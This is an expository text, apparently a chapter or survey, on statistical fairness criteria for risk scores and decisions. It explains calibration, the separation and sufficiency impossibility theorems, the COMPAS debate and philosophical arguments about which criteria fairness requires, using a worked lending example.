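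This lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, but its decisions violate predictive parity. Calibration compares people with the same score, while predictive parity compares everyone above the threshold, whose scores may differ. When scores are calibrated, the positive predictive value is the average score of the people selected. Every borrower in group A scored 0.8, so the group's positive predictive value is 0.8. In group B, 80 borrowers scored 0.8 and 240 scored 0.4, so the value is 0.5. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.5, everyone with a loan has a score of 0.8 and predictive parity holds, but equalized odds no longer does. Where base rates differ, decisions that include any false positives cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency, as the next section proves.

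COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, failed sufficiency between women and men in data from Broward County, Florida. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would therefore have been too harsh on women.

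A lender can also discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by zip code. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of applicants from the north of a city would repay and 10% of those from the south would. Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, 800 in group A and 200 in group B live in the north, so the base rates are still 50% and 20%. The bank gives each applicant the repayment rate for their part of the city, 0.6 or 0.1, so its scores are calibrated within groups.

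With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to everyone in the north and no one in the south. In both groups, 60% of borrowers and 10% of refused applicants would repay, so its decisions fully satisfy sufficiency. Yet among people who would repay, it refuses 40% of group B (80 of 200) and only 4% of group A (20 of 500). It also makes 400 bad loans, compared with 260 in the original example. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, and warn that an inexperienced designer could produce the same effect by leaving out important predictors.

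An even cruder score gives every applicant their group's average, which in the lending example is 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. These scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 gives loans to everyone in group A and no one in group B. Calibration therefore needs to be judged together with how well the scores distinguish between members of the same group.

### Why ordinary training tends toward sufficiency

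Engineers usually train a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible on average, with no fairness constraint. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that this tends to produce sufficiency. They define the sufficiency gap as the average, over everyone, of how far the outcome rate for people with a given score changes when group membership is also known:

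sufficiency gap = average of |P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, A)|

Let L be the model's average squared error, (S − Y)², and let L* be the error of the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. Then:

sufficiency gap ≤ 4√(L − L*)

If a model's error is 0.0001 above the best possible, the gap is at most 0.04, or four percentage points. If the error is 0.01 above, the limit is 0.4, which is too loose to be very useful. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, an excess error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the gap within that group is at most 0.2.

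Liu and colleagues give three conditions for ordinary training to achieve this. The type of model must be flexible enough to capture the real patterns, there must be enough training data, and group membership must be at least approximately predictable from the available features. The last condition matters when the same features correspond to different risks in different groups. In Broward County, for example, women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that did not account for gender overstated women's risk.

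The same training violates separation when base rates differ and the outcome is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues measure the separation gap by comparing average scores among people with the same outcome, and prove that:

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2√(L − L*)

Here Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate, and C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best score cannot explain. In the lending example, Q is 0.15. If the four scores are the best possible, C is about 0.58 and the separation gap is at least 0.087. More data of the same kind would not reduce this minimum, but better features could reduce it by lowering C.

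To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression models on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Even when the models did not use race or gender, the confidence intervals for the groups' outcome rates overlapped in each tenth of the score range. As they added training data, the sufficiency gap for race shrank toward zero, but the separation gap did not. *Classification* reports similar results for a random forest, a more flexible type of model, trained on newer census data from California, Texas and Florida. The random forest's scores were close to calibrated for men and women and for the three largest racial groups.

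Requiring sufficiency may therefore change little about how engineers build models. Liu and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is an appropriate standard only where people would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair if it had enough data. Their guarantee also applies only to the label used in training. The health care algorithm in the previous section was nearly calibrated for cost but far from calibrated for health.

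### Measuring a violation

Exact equality is rare in real data, so analysts report how far a system is from it. The simplest measure is the absolute difference between two groups' rates. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes these differences as standard in fairness evaluations of yes-or-no predictions, with zero meaning parity. At a threshold of 0.4, the lender's demographic parity difference is 18 percentage points and its predictive parity difference is 30 percentage points.

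Equalized odds involves two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and averaging them with their signs can cancel them out. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that averages them this way. Suppose group A has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, while group B has 80% and 20%. The gaps are +10 and −10 points, so the average is zero even though the model is less accurate for group B on both counts. Averaging the absolute gaps, or reporting the larger absolute gap, avoids this.

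For scores, an analyst can compare two groups across every threshold by measuring the area between their cumulative distribution curves. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists this area among its measures of demographic parity. The area is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is 0.30 for the four scores in the example.

The other common approach is to divide one rate by the other. For demographic parity, the lender's ratio is 32% / 50% = 0.64. US employment guidelines use this ratio in the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. The guidelines date from August 25, 1978, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Questions & Answers*.

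A lender that applied this rule would fail, because its ratio of 0.64 is below 0.8. To pass, it could raise group B's rate to 40%, four-fifths of group A's 50%, by making 400 loans in group B instead of 320. It could also pass by cutting group A's loans from 500 to 400, which would help no one in group B. The rule has become a convention in fairness research well beyond hiring, but the arithmetic does not determine its legal force.

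Differences and ratios can give opposite impressions. If a company hires 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another, the difference is one point but the ratio is 0.5. If it hires 99% and 98%, the difference is still one point but the ratio is 0.99, even though the second group's rejection rate is twice as high. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* reports both kinds of measure for a similar reason. Neither measure shows how much of a gap is due to chance. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that comparing a single number with a fixed cutoff such as 0.8 can produce false alarms for small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

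### Which criteria researchers use most

Independence and separation dominate research on fairness in software. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) counted the measures used in 95 studies. Average odds difference, a measure of separation, appeared in 26 studies, demographic parity in 25, equal opportunity in 24 and the selection ratio in 13. Many studies used several measures; 28 used at least one measure of separation, and 26 used at least one measure of independence. The paper's list of common measures includes none for sufficiency.

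Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe independence as the most widely adopted criterion, but they include predictive parity among the four most widely used measures, along with demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, lists only the last three among the most commonly referenced measures.

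Independence is appealing partly for practical reasons. *Classification* notes that it is often the easiest criterion to work with mathematically. It also requires no outcome data, so a lender can check it on the day it makes its decisions. To test separation or sufficiency, the lender has to wait until borrowers repay or default.

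## Why the group criteria cannot all hold at once

In May 2016 the US news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the reoffending score used in Broward County, was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share rated "higher risk" was nearly twice as large for Black defendants as for White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the share rated "lower risk" was much larger for White defendants.

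Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, analyzed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (equivant now sells Northpointe's products). It argued mainly that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for Black and White people, since roughly six in ten people with that rating in each group reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
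|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: rated lower risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Here a positive outcome (Y = 1) is bad, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in the lending example a false negative harms the applicant.

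Both calculations were right. ProPublica grouped people by what they later did and looked at their ratings, while Northpointe grouped them by rating and looked at what they later did. ProPublica replied that Northpointe had described how well the score served judges, and that the score looked very different to defendants wrongly rated as future criminals.

The data had two weaknesses that neither calculation fixes. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The other weakness is that "reoffended" means "was arrested again". US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives may have committed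 crimes without getting caught.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the conflict between group criteria to debates in the 1960s and 1970s about educational and employment tests. Darlington, Thorndike, Cole, Petersen and Novick, among others, proposed or compared definitions of a fair test, and researchers in the field found that the definitions could not all hold at once.

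### Equal predictive values force unequal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have passed both tests. The proof needs only the counts in a confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. The group has pN positives, so there are pN × TPR true positives. It has (1 − p)N negatives, so there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. Since PPV is the share of selected people who are true positives, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

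FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the decisions produce no false positives or no true positives. For example, a lender would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity if it lent only to people it was certain would repay and approved 40% of the people in each group who would repay.

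In the lending example, group A has a base rate of 50%, a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and a PPV of 80%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25. If the lender gives group B the same value as group A for any two of TPR, FPR and PPV, the formula determines the third.

| Rates that match group A's | TPR in group B | FPR in group B | PPV in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 80% | 20% | 50% |
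| TPR and PPV | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| FPR and PPV | 320% (impossible) | 20% | 80% |

The first row shows the lender's current decisions. To achieve the second, it would have to lend to 160 of the 200 good risks in group B and only 40 of the 800 bad ones, which would take much more accurate predictions than it has. Raising its threshold to 0.5 brought group B's PPV to 80% but reduced the TPR to 32%. No lender could achieve the third row without also changing its decisions in group A, however good its model.

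COMPAS had a similar problem. Chouldechova calculated that the score would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%, to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate while keeping its predictive value for them at the White level of 59.1%.

Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when the cutoff for "higher risk" was 7 out of 10. Critics had suggested that ProPublica's cutoff, scores above 4, was too low. The imbalance also remained among defendants with few or no earlier offenses. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

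These differences matter if a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose it adds 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than White defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)). Among people who would reoffend, the gap would be about 2.4 months. Both gaps would exist even if the rating had the same predictive value for each group.

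### Calibrated scores and equal average scores

Chouldechova's result is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- Positives have the same average score in each group.
- Negatives have the same average score in each group.

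The last two are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match and not only the average.

Let y be the average score of a group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. Because calibrated scores match the share of positives at each score, adding up everyone's scores gives the number of positives. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate:

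p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

This rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Group A's base rate of 0.5 gives 1 − y = x, and group B's base rate of 0.2 gives 1 − y = 4x. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1. The same is true for any two different base rates, because (1 − p)/p has a different value for each. Every negative must then score 0 and every positive must score 1, so the predictions are perfect.

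The lender's scores are calibrated but not perfect, so the two groups' average scores must differ for at least one repayment outcome. People who would repay average 0.68 in group A and 0.49 in group B, and people who would not repay average 0.32 and 0.13. In both cases, members of group B score lower on average than members of group A who will behave the same way.

The only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions, though it would be useless for choosing between applicants. The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. More data would not remove the conflict, since Kleinberg and colleagues assume the scorer already knows the exact risk for every combination of features.

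### The other two conflicts

Independence conflicts with separation because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate. The lender selects a share TPR of a group's good risks and a share FPR of its bad ones, so:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap between their base rates. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) derives this formula. For the lender, the gap is 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points, with selection rates of 50% and 32%. When base rates differ, the gap disappears only if TPR = FPR, which means good and bad risks have the same chance of a loan.

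McNamara concludes from the same formula that when decisions are better than a lottery but imperfect, equalized odds always makes the selection gap smaller than the base-rate gap. A lender that satisfies equalized odds therefore moves part of the way toward demographic parity, even if unintentionally. If its predictions later improve, the selection gap widens toward the full 30-point base-rate gap.

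Independence also conflicts with sufficiency. In each group, calibrated scores average to the base rate, so the lender's scores average 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Independence would require equal averages. The conflict holds even for a perfect predictor. It also holds for scores that are sufficient but not calibrated, because replacing each score with the repayment rate at that score makes the scores calibrated and preserves any independence.

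| Pair of criteria | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | only perfect predictions |
| Independence and sufficiency | nothing |

The last row is about full sufficiency. Predictive parity is only half of sufficiency for decisions, and it can hold together with demographic parity. Suppose the lender approves the 80 people in group B who score 0.8 and a random 80 of the 500 people in group A with the same score. It then selects 8% of each group, and about 80% of borrowers in each group repay. But about 47% of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, compared with 15% in group B.

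The conflict between independence and separation also limits fair representation learning, a popular remedy. Engineers transform the data to remove information about group membership, hoping that any model trained on the result will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and the transformed data satisfy both criteria, those data contain no information about the outcome.

When people belong to several groups, even a single criterion can be impossible to satisfy for all of those groups at once. Stewart (2022) showed in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that removing a bias between, for example, racial groups can make it impossible to remove the same bias between men and women.

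### Does any checklist certify fairness?

Each of the classical theorems concerns a particular combination of criteria. The "Pokémon theorem" of Matsui Smola and Smola applies to any finite list of criteria. If the data for two groups have different distributions, a model that passes every criterion on the list still fails some criterion that is not on it.

Suppose everyone in group A earns $30,000, while half of group B earns $20,000 and the other half $40,000. The groups pass a test for equal average income but fail a test for equal shares earning above $35,000, because the share is 0% in group A and 50% in group B. Two other groups could pass both tests and still differ in some other way.

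The general proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector δ in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion is a direction v in that space, and it holds when v is perpendicular to δ, that is, when their inner product ⟨v, δ⟩ is 0. Even if every criterion on the list holds, δ is itself a direction and can be used as a criterion. This criterion fails unless the groups' data are identical, because ⟨δ, δ⟩ is the squared length of δ, which is otherwise greater than 0. The proof doesn't use base rates, so it applies even when they are equal.

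The proof is sound, but the step from "the groups' data differ" to "the model may be unfair" needs an extra premise. Matsui Smola and Smola call the distance that remains between the two groups' data "residual unfairness", but this distance does not depend on how the lender uses the data. Suppose two groups have identical finances, but one tends to apply in the morning and the other in the evening, and the lender ignores the time. Group membership does not affect anyone's chance of a loan, yet a criterion that compares average application times still counts as violated.

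Identical data for two groups do not guarantee fairness either. If an oximeter's bias exactly cancelled a real difference in blood oxygen between the groups, their readings would pass every comparison despite the bias.

I therefore read the theorem as a result about data, namely that no finite list of comparisons can prove that two groups' data have the same distribution.

Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a remaining difference matters for a decision "depends on the application". In real audits, a system can still pass the tests someone chose and fail another that people care about, as the bank's did when it scored applicants only by zip code.

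The theorem also applies only to data that can take infinitely many values. The lender's model produces only four scores, so equal selection rates at three thresholds would prove that the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Even with richer data, a short list of criteria can detect most of the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola tested lists made up of the directions in which the data vary most. To reduce the squared distance between the groups to 10% of its original value, they needed 2 criteria for Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a census income dataset, and 30 for White and non-White respondents in a California one.

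### Settling for approximate equality

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, so an obvious response is to accept small gaps. How small they can be depends on the base rates and on how accurate the scores are. For calibrated scores, a formula from Matsui Smola and Smola gives the exact relationship, with subscripts for the two groups:

p_B(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − x_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − y_A + x_A)

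The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps in average scores, one among positives and one among negatives. The right side is the gap in base rates multiplied by group A's average errors. For the lender, the right side is 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.19. If the base rates were 50% and 48% and group A's scores stayed the same, it would be only about 0.013, which few people would worry about. With the actual base rates, reducing it to 0.01 would require cutting group A's errors from 0.64 to about 0.03. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that scores can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

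For COMPAS, equalizing error rates would require a moderate compromise in predictive value. If Black defendants had the same error rates as White defendants, their predictive value would be about 70% under Chouldechova's formula, compared with 59% for White defendants. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in predictive values makes a wide range of error rates possible. A court could get closer to equal error rates by using a different cutoff for each race, though whether it should is a moral and legal question. Hsu and colleagues (2022) treat the choice as an optimization problem and search for decisions that come close to meeting several criteria at once.

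### Different criteria for scores and decisions

Another way around the conflict is to require that the scores be calibrated and that the decisions have equal error rates. The lender in the running example meets both requirements at a threshold of 0.4. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because the lender's average scores still differ between groups and its decisions still violate predictive parity.

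Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) worked out when scores that allow this combination exist. The combination suits a lender that sees the scores and an applicant who cares about the chance of a loan. It is less helpful to someone who sees only the decisions, such as an investor buying the loans, because loans to group B are much riskier. It can also fail when the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.5, the same lender's error rates are far apart.

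### Changing the base rates

The theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where people choose their behavior partly in response to how an institution will classify them. A taxpayer, for example, may comply with the rules hoping to avoid an audit.

In their model, complying costs a person c, and a favorable decision is worth r. Complying raises the chance of a favorable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if:

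c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this limit. Some people have negative costs, so they would comply without any incentive. An institution can equalize the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions, then adjust r until the same share of each group complies. The two groups then have equal base rates and equal error rates, so their confusion matrices are identical and predictive parity also holds.

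Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model, but r may have to differ between groups. They give three examples in which costs follow a normal distribution:

| Average cost (standard deviation) | Compliance without incentives | What equalizes compliance | Compliance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0 (1); Y: 1 (1) | X: 50%; Y: 16% | higher stakes for group Y | 50% in both |
| X: 0 (2); Y: 1 (1) | X: 50%; Y: 16% | the same reward in both groups | 84% in both |
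| X: 0 (2); Y: −1 (1) | X: 50%; Y: 84% | the same penalty for complying in both groups | 16% in both |

The second example turns out well, since everyone faces the same stakes and more people comply. In the third, equal stakes achieve statistical fairness only by discouraging people from following the rules. In the first, group Y faces higher costs throughout, so no common value of r can work. If TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%, and a favorable decision is worth 1 to members of group X, it has to be worth about 2.7 to members of group Y. The institution would have to reward or punish two people with the same decision differently because they belong to different groups.

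Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. The comparison is imperfect because those policies depend on a person's own income. A fine that depended on group membership would charge two people with the same income and conduct different amounts.

The result is mathematical, and to use it an institution would need to know how costs are distributed in each group. Penn and Patty also note that it does not apply where the behavior is fixed or already in the past, as with a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. Lending falls in between, because a better reward for repaying might persuade some borrowers to put their loan ahead of other spending but would not help someone who had lost their job and could not pay.

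## Which statistical criteria fairness requires

The impossibility theorems prove that no imperfect score can satisfy every group criterion when base rates differ. This makes fair prediction impossible only if fairness requires all of the criteria. If a fair system can have unequal error rates, a lender with calibrated scores may have nothing to correct.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examined eleven criteria and argued that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. Here, a predictor is fair if it does not treat anyone unfairly because of their group. The argument is about predictions, and people can still use a fair prediction unfairly.

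### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. A predictor that reads the labels on coins, described below, is fair.
3. That predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria.

It follows that fairness does not require those ten.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

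Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. Then 10 people in room A get heads (9 + 1), and so do 10 people in room B (6 + 4). The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so unequal base rates can't explain the differences below.

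| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 7/8 = 87.5% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
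| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row shows a criterion that requires the two rooms to match, and the rooms differ in every row. Calibration is the only criterion the predictor satisfies. Of the people who score 0.75, 75% get heads, and the share of heads matches the score for every other label.

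Hedden argues that nobody would lose out because of their room even if someone attached prizes to the predictions. This is a reply to the objection that nothing in the example can be unfair because nothing depends on the predictions. The same point holds without coins if borrowers are assigned to two rooms at random and any calibrated predictor estimates their risk of default. Past discrimination may have damaged some borrowers' finances, but the predictor does not treat anyone worse for being in a particular room.

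### Why one threshold can produce unequal error rates

The rooms differ because outcomes in room A are easier to predict. Most of its coins clearly favor one side, while every coin in room B is close to even. This is an example of infra-marginality. Marginal cases are people close to the threshold, and infra-marginal cases are people well past it. The threshold determines how a system treats marginal cases, but error rates also depend on how many people are far from it.

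With calibrated scores, a person who scores s has a 1 − s chance of being negative. For a threshold t, a group's false positive rate is therefore:

FPR = (sum of 1 − s over people who score at least t) / (sum of 1 − s over everyone in the group)

In room A this is (12 × 0.25) / (12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.875) = 3/10. In room B it is (10 × 0.4) / (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6) = 4/10. Both rooms have the same threshold, but their scores are spread differently.

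Predictive values can mislead in the same way. An auditor who saw that 75% of "heads" predictions were right in room A and 60% in room B might conclude that people in room A had to meet a stricter standard. Ayres raised this problem in 2002 in work on racial disparities in policing, and Corbett-Davies and Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms. They would compare marginal cases. In lending, the riskiest borrower approved in each group should pose the same risk.

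Hedden acknowledges that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, unlike the two rooms. But when base rates differ, the spreads must differ too. The lender in the running example has equal error rates at a threshold of 0.4 and very unequal ones at 0.5, although it treats people with equal scores alike at both thresholds.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that the result applies to most real predictions. Someone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a score such as COMPAS has to rely on what similar defendants did, because a court can't release the same defendant over and over.

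They argue that this difference matters morally. Suppose one insurer sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record, while another uses the records of other people of the same age, so a careful driver may pay for other people's accidents. Many philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which the second insurer seems to violate. A large enough benefit can outweigh this right.

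On this view, judging people by what others did needs a justification, which may partly be that the resulting mistakes are shared fairly among groups. Equalized odds could be one way to define "fairly". Viganò and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, but they argue that a criterion could be unnecessary for fair predictions in general and still be necessary for those based on other people's data.

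Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies with a slightly different example, in which the coins come from factory runs and all coins in a run have the same bias. Each label gives the share of heads among earlier coins from that run. The labels depend on data about other coins, but the predictor seems as fair as before. This reply only partly answers the objection, because nobody thinks a coin has a right to be treated as an individual.

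The version with borrowers answers it better. A lender could base those predictions entirely on other people's repayment records. A borrower might complain about being judged by what strangers did, but borrowers in both rooms would have the same complaint, and error rates could still differ between the rooms. Hedden concedes, however, that unlike race or sex, room membership has never been a basis for oppression and doesn't affect anyone's behavior. The example shows that fairness does not require equal error rates for every way of dividing people up, but it is less conclusive about groups that have suffered discrimination.

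There are two other ways to resist the argument. The first is to object that the coin predictor, unlike any real predictor, knows everyone's true chances, so the example is different in kind from the cases equalized odds is meant for. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) are sympathetic to this objection in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. The second is to redefine an error as being wrong about whether a coin favors heads, rather than about how it lands. The predictor then makes no errors, and both rooms have error rates of zero. Under this definition the example no longer violates equalized odds, but an auditor would struggle to test the criterion because nobody can observe a defendant's underlying risk.

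### Does fairness require calibration?

The coin predictor is calibrated because its labels are true, but this does not show that fairness requires calibration. The usual argument for requiring it is that a score should mean the same thing regardless of a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot guarantee this because everyone belongs to many groups.

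Suppose that Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk score of 8 out of 10. In Hu's invented data, the risk among people with that score depends on which of Emily's groups one considers:

| People who score 8 | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| 20-year-old white women | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, since Black people and 35-year-olds who score 8 also have an 80% risk, but not by sex, since men who score 8 have a 92.5% risk. A judge who knows that the scores are calibrated by race still doesn't know whether to treat Emily's risk as 80%, 70% or 67.5%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong.

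COMPAS has the same problem in practice, since its scores in Broward County were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

Calibration by race still provides a weaker guarantee, that a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for race. Hu thinks a guarantee about group averages is little comfort to the person being scored, and leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. Calibration does at least remove one reason for treating two people with the same score differently.

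Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, compares risk scores with hiring. Suppose that, because of past sexism, 60% of the men who apply for a job are qualified but only 40% of the women are. The employer judges every application by the same standard, and for both sexes rates 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants as qualified. If 100 men and 100 women apply, 56 men are rated qualified, of whom 48 (86%) are, and 44 women are rated qualified, of whom 32 (73%) are. The same rating therefore means different things for men and women. To correct this, the employer could demand more of women than of men with similar applications, but few people would consider that fairer.

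This leads to three claims that can't all be true:

- A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the same standard should apply to algorithms and ordinary hiring. He is less sure which claim to give up, but tentatively favors allowing violations of calibration in some cases where base rates differ.

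Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They adopt a definition under which a practice usually counts as discrimination only if it leaves some social group worse off. In their first case, people use scores to choose films. Watching a film is worth +1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who does not, and skipping it is worth 0. If the chance of liking a film is p, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it is worth watching when p is above 0.5. If women's scores match their true chances and men's do not, men will watch some films they should have skipped and skip some they should have watched.

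Equal error rates would not solve this. Suppose men and women wrongly choose the same number of films, but the men had a 10% chance of liking each of theirs and the women a 40% chance. The men then lose an average of 0.8 per mistake, and the women lose 0.2.

In the second case, a judge sees only whether a defendant is "high risk" or "low risk". The designers have set different cutoffs for men and women to equalize their error rates, so "high risk" means a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count only the harm of keeping someone in prison who would not reoffend. Men and women who would not reoffend are equally likely to suffer this harm, so neither group is worse off.

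This conclusion depends on which people one counts. If 60% of men and 80% of women would not reoffend, and 20% of those people in each group stay in prison, then 12% of all the men and 16% of all the women are wrongly imprisoned. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that the harm averaged over everyone in each group need not be equal. They suggest that one can justify looking separately at people who would not reoffend because those people deserve different treatment from people who would.

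Fleisher offers a simpler counterexample. A city is deciding which houses to clear of lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have it, but removal is cheap compared with the harm of poisoning a child, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. The score is not calibrated, since a 10 means a higher risk of lead in a Black homeowner's house, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration can reply that this "score" is a decision, and that the city could estimate each house's risk with calibrated scores and then set the threshold for removal at zero.

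### Base rate tracking and spanning

Some philosophers have looked for a weaker criterion that keeps what is attractive about calibration. In 2022 Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, on which a system may treat groups differently only as much as the groups really differ. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define it as follows:

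(average score in group A) − p_A = (average score in group B) − p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' base rates. Calibrated scores always satisfy this, because each group's average score equals its base rate, so both sides are zero. Uncalibrated scores can also satisfy it, for example if they are 0.1 too high for everyone.

Base rate tracking can detect unfairness that sufficiency misses. Suppose a bank gives loan applicants from the north of a city a score of 0.9 and those from the south a score of 0.1, but 60% of northern applicants and 40% of southern applicants repay. If these repayment rates are the same in groups A and B, the scores satisfy sufficiency. Now suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. The average scores are then 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, while the base rates of repayment are 0.56 and 0.44. The gap between the groups is four times as large in the scores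 (0.48) as in the base rates (0.12).

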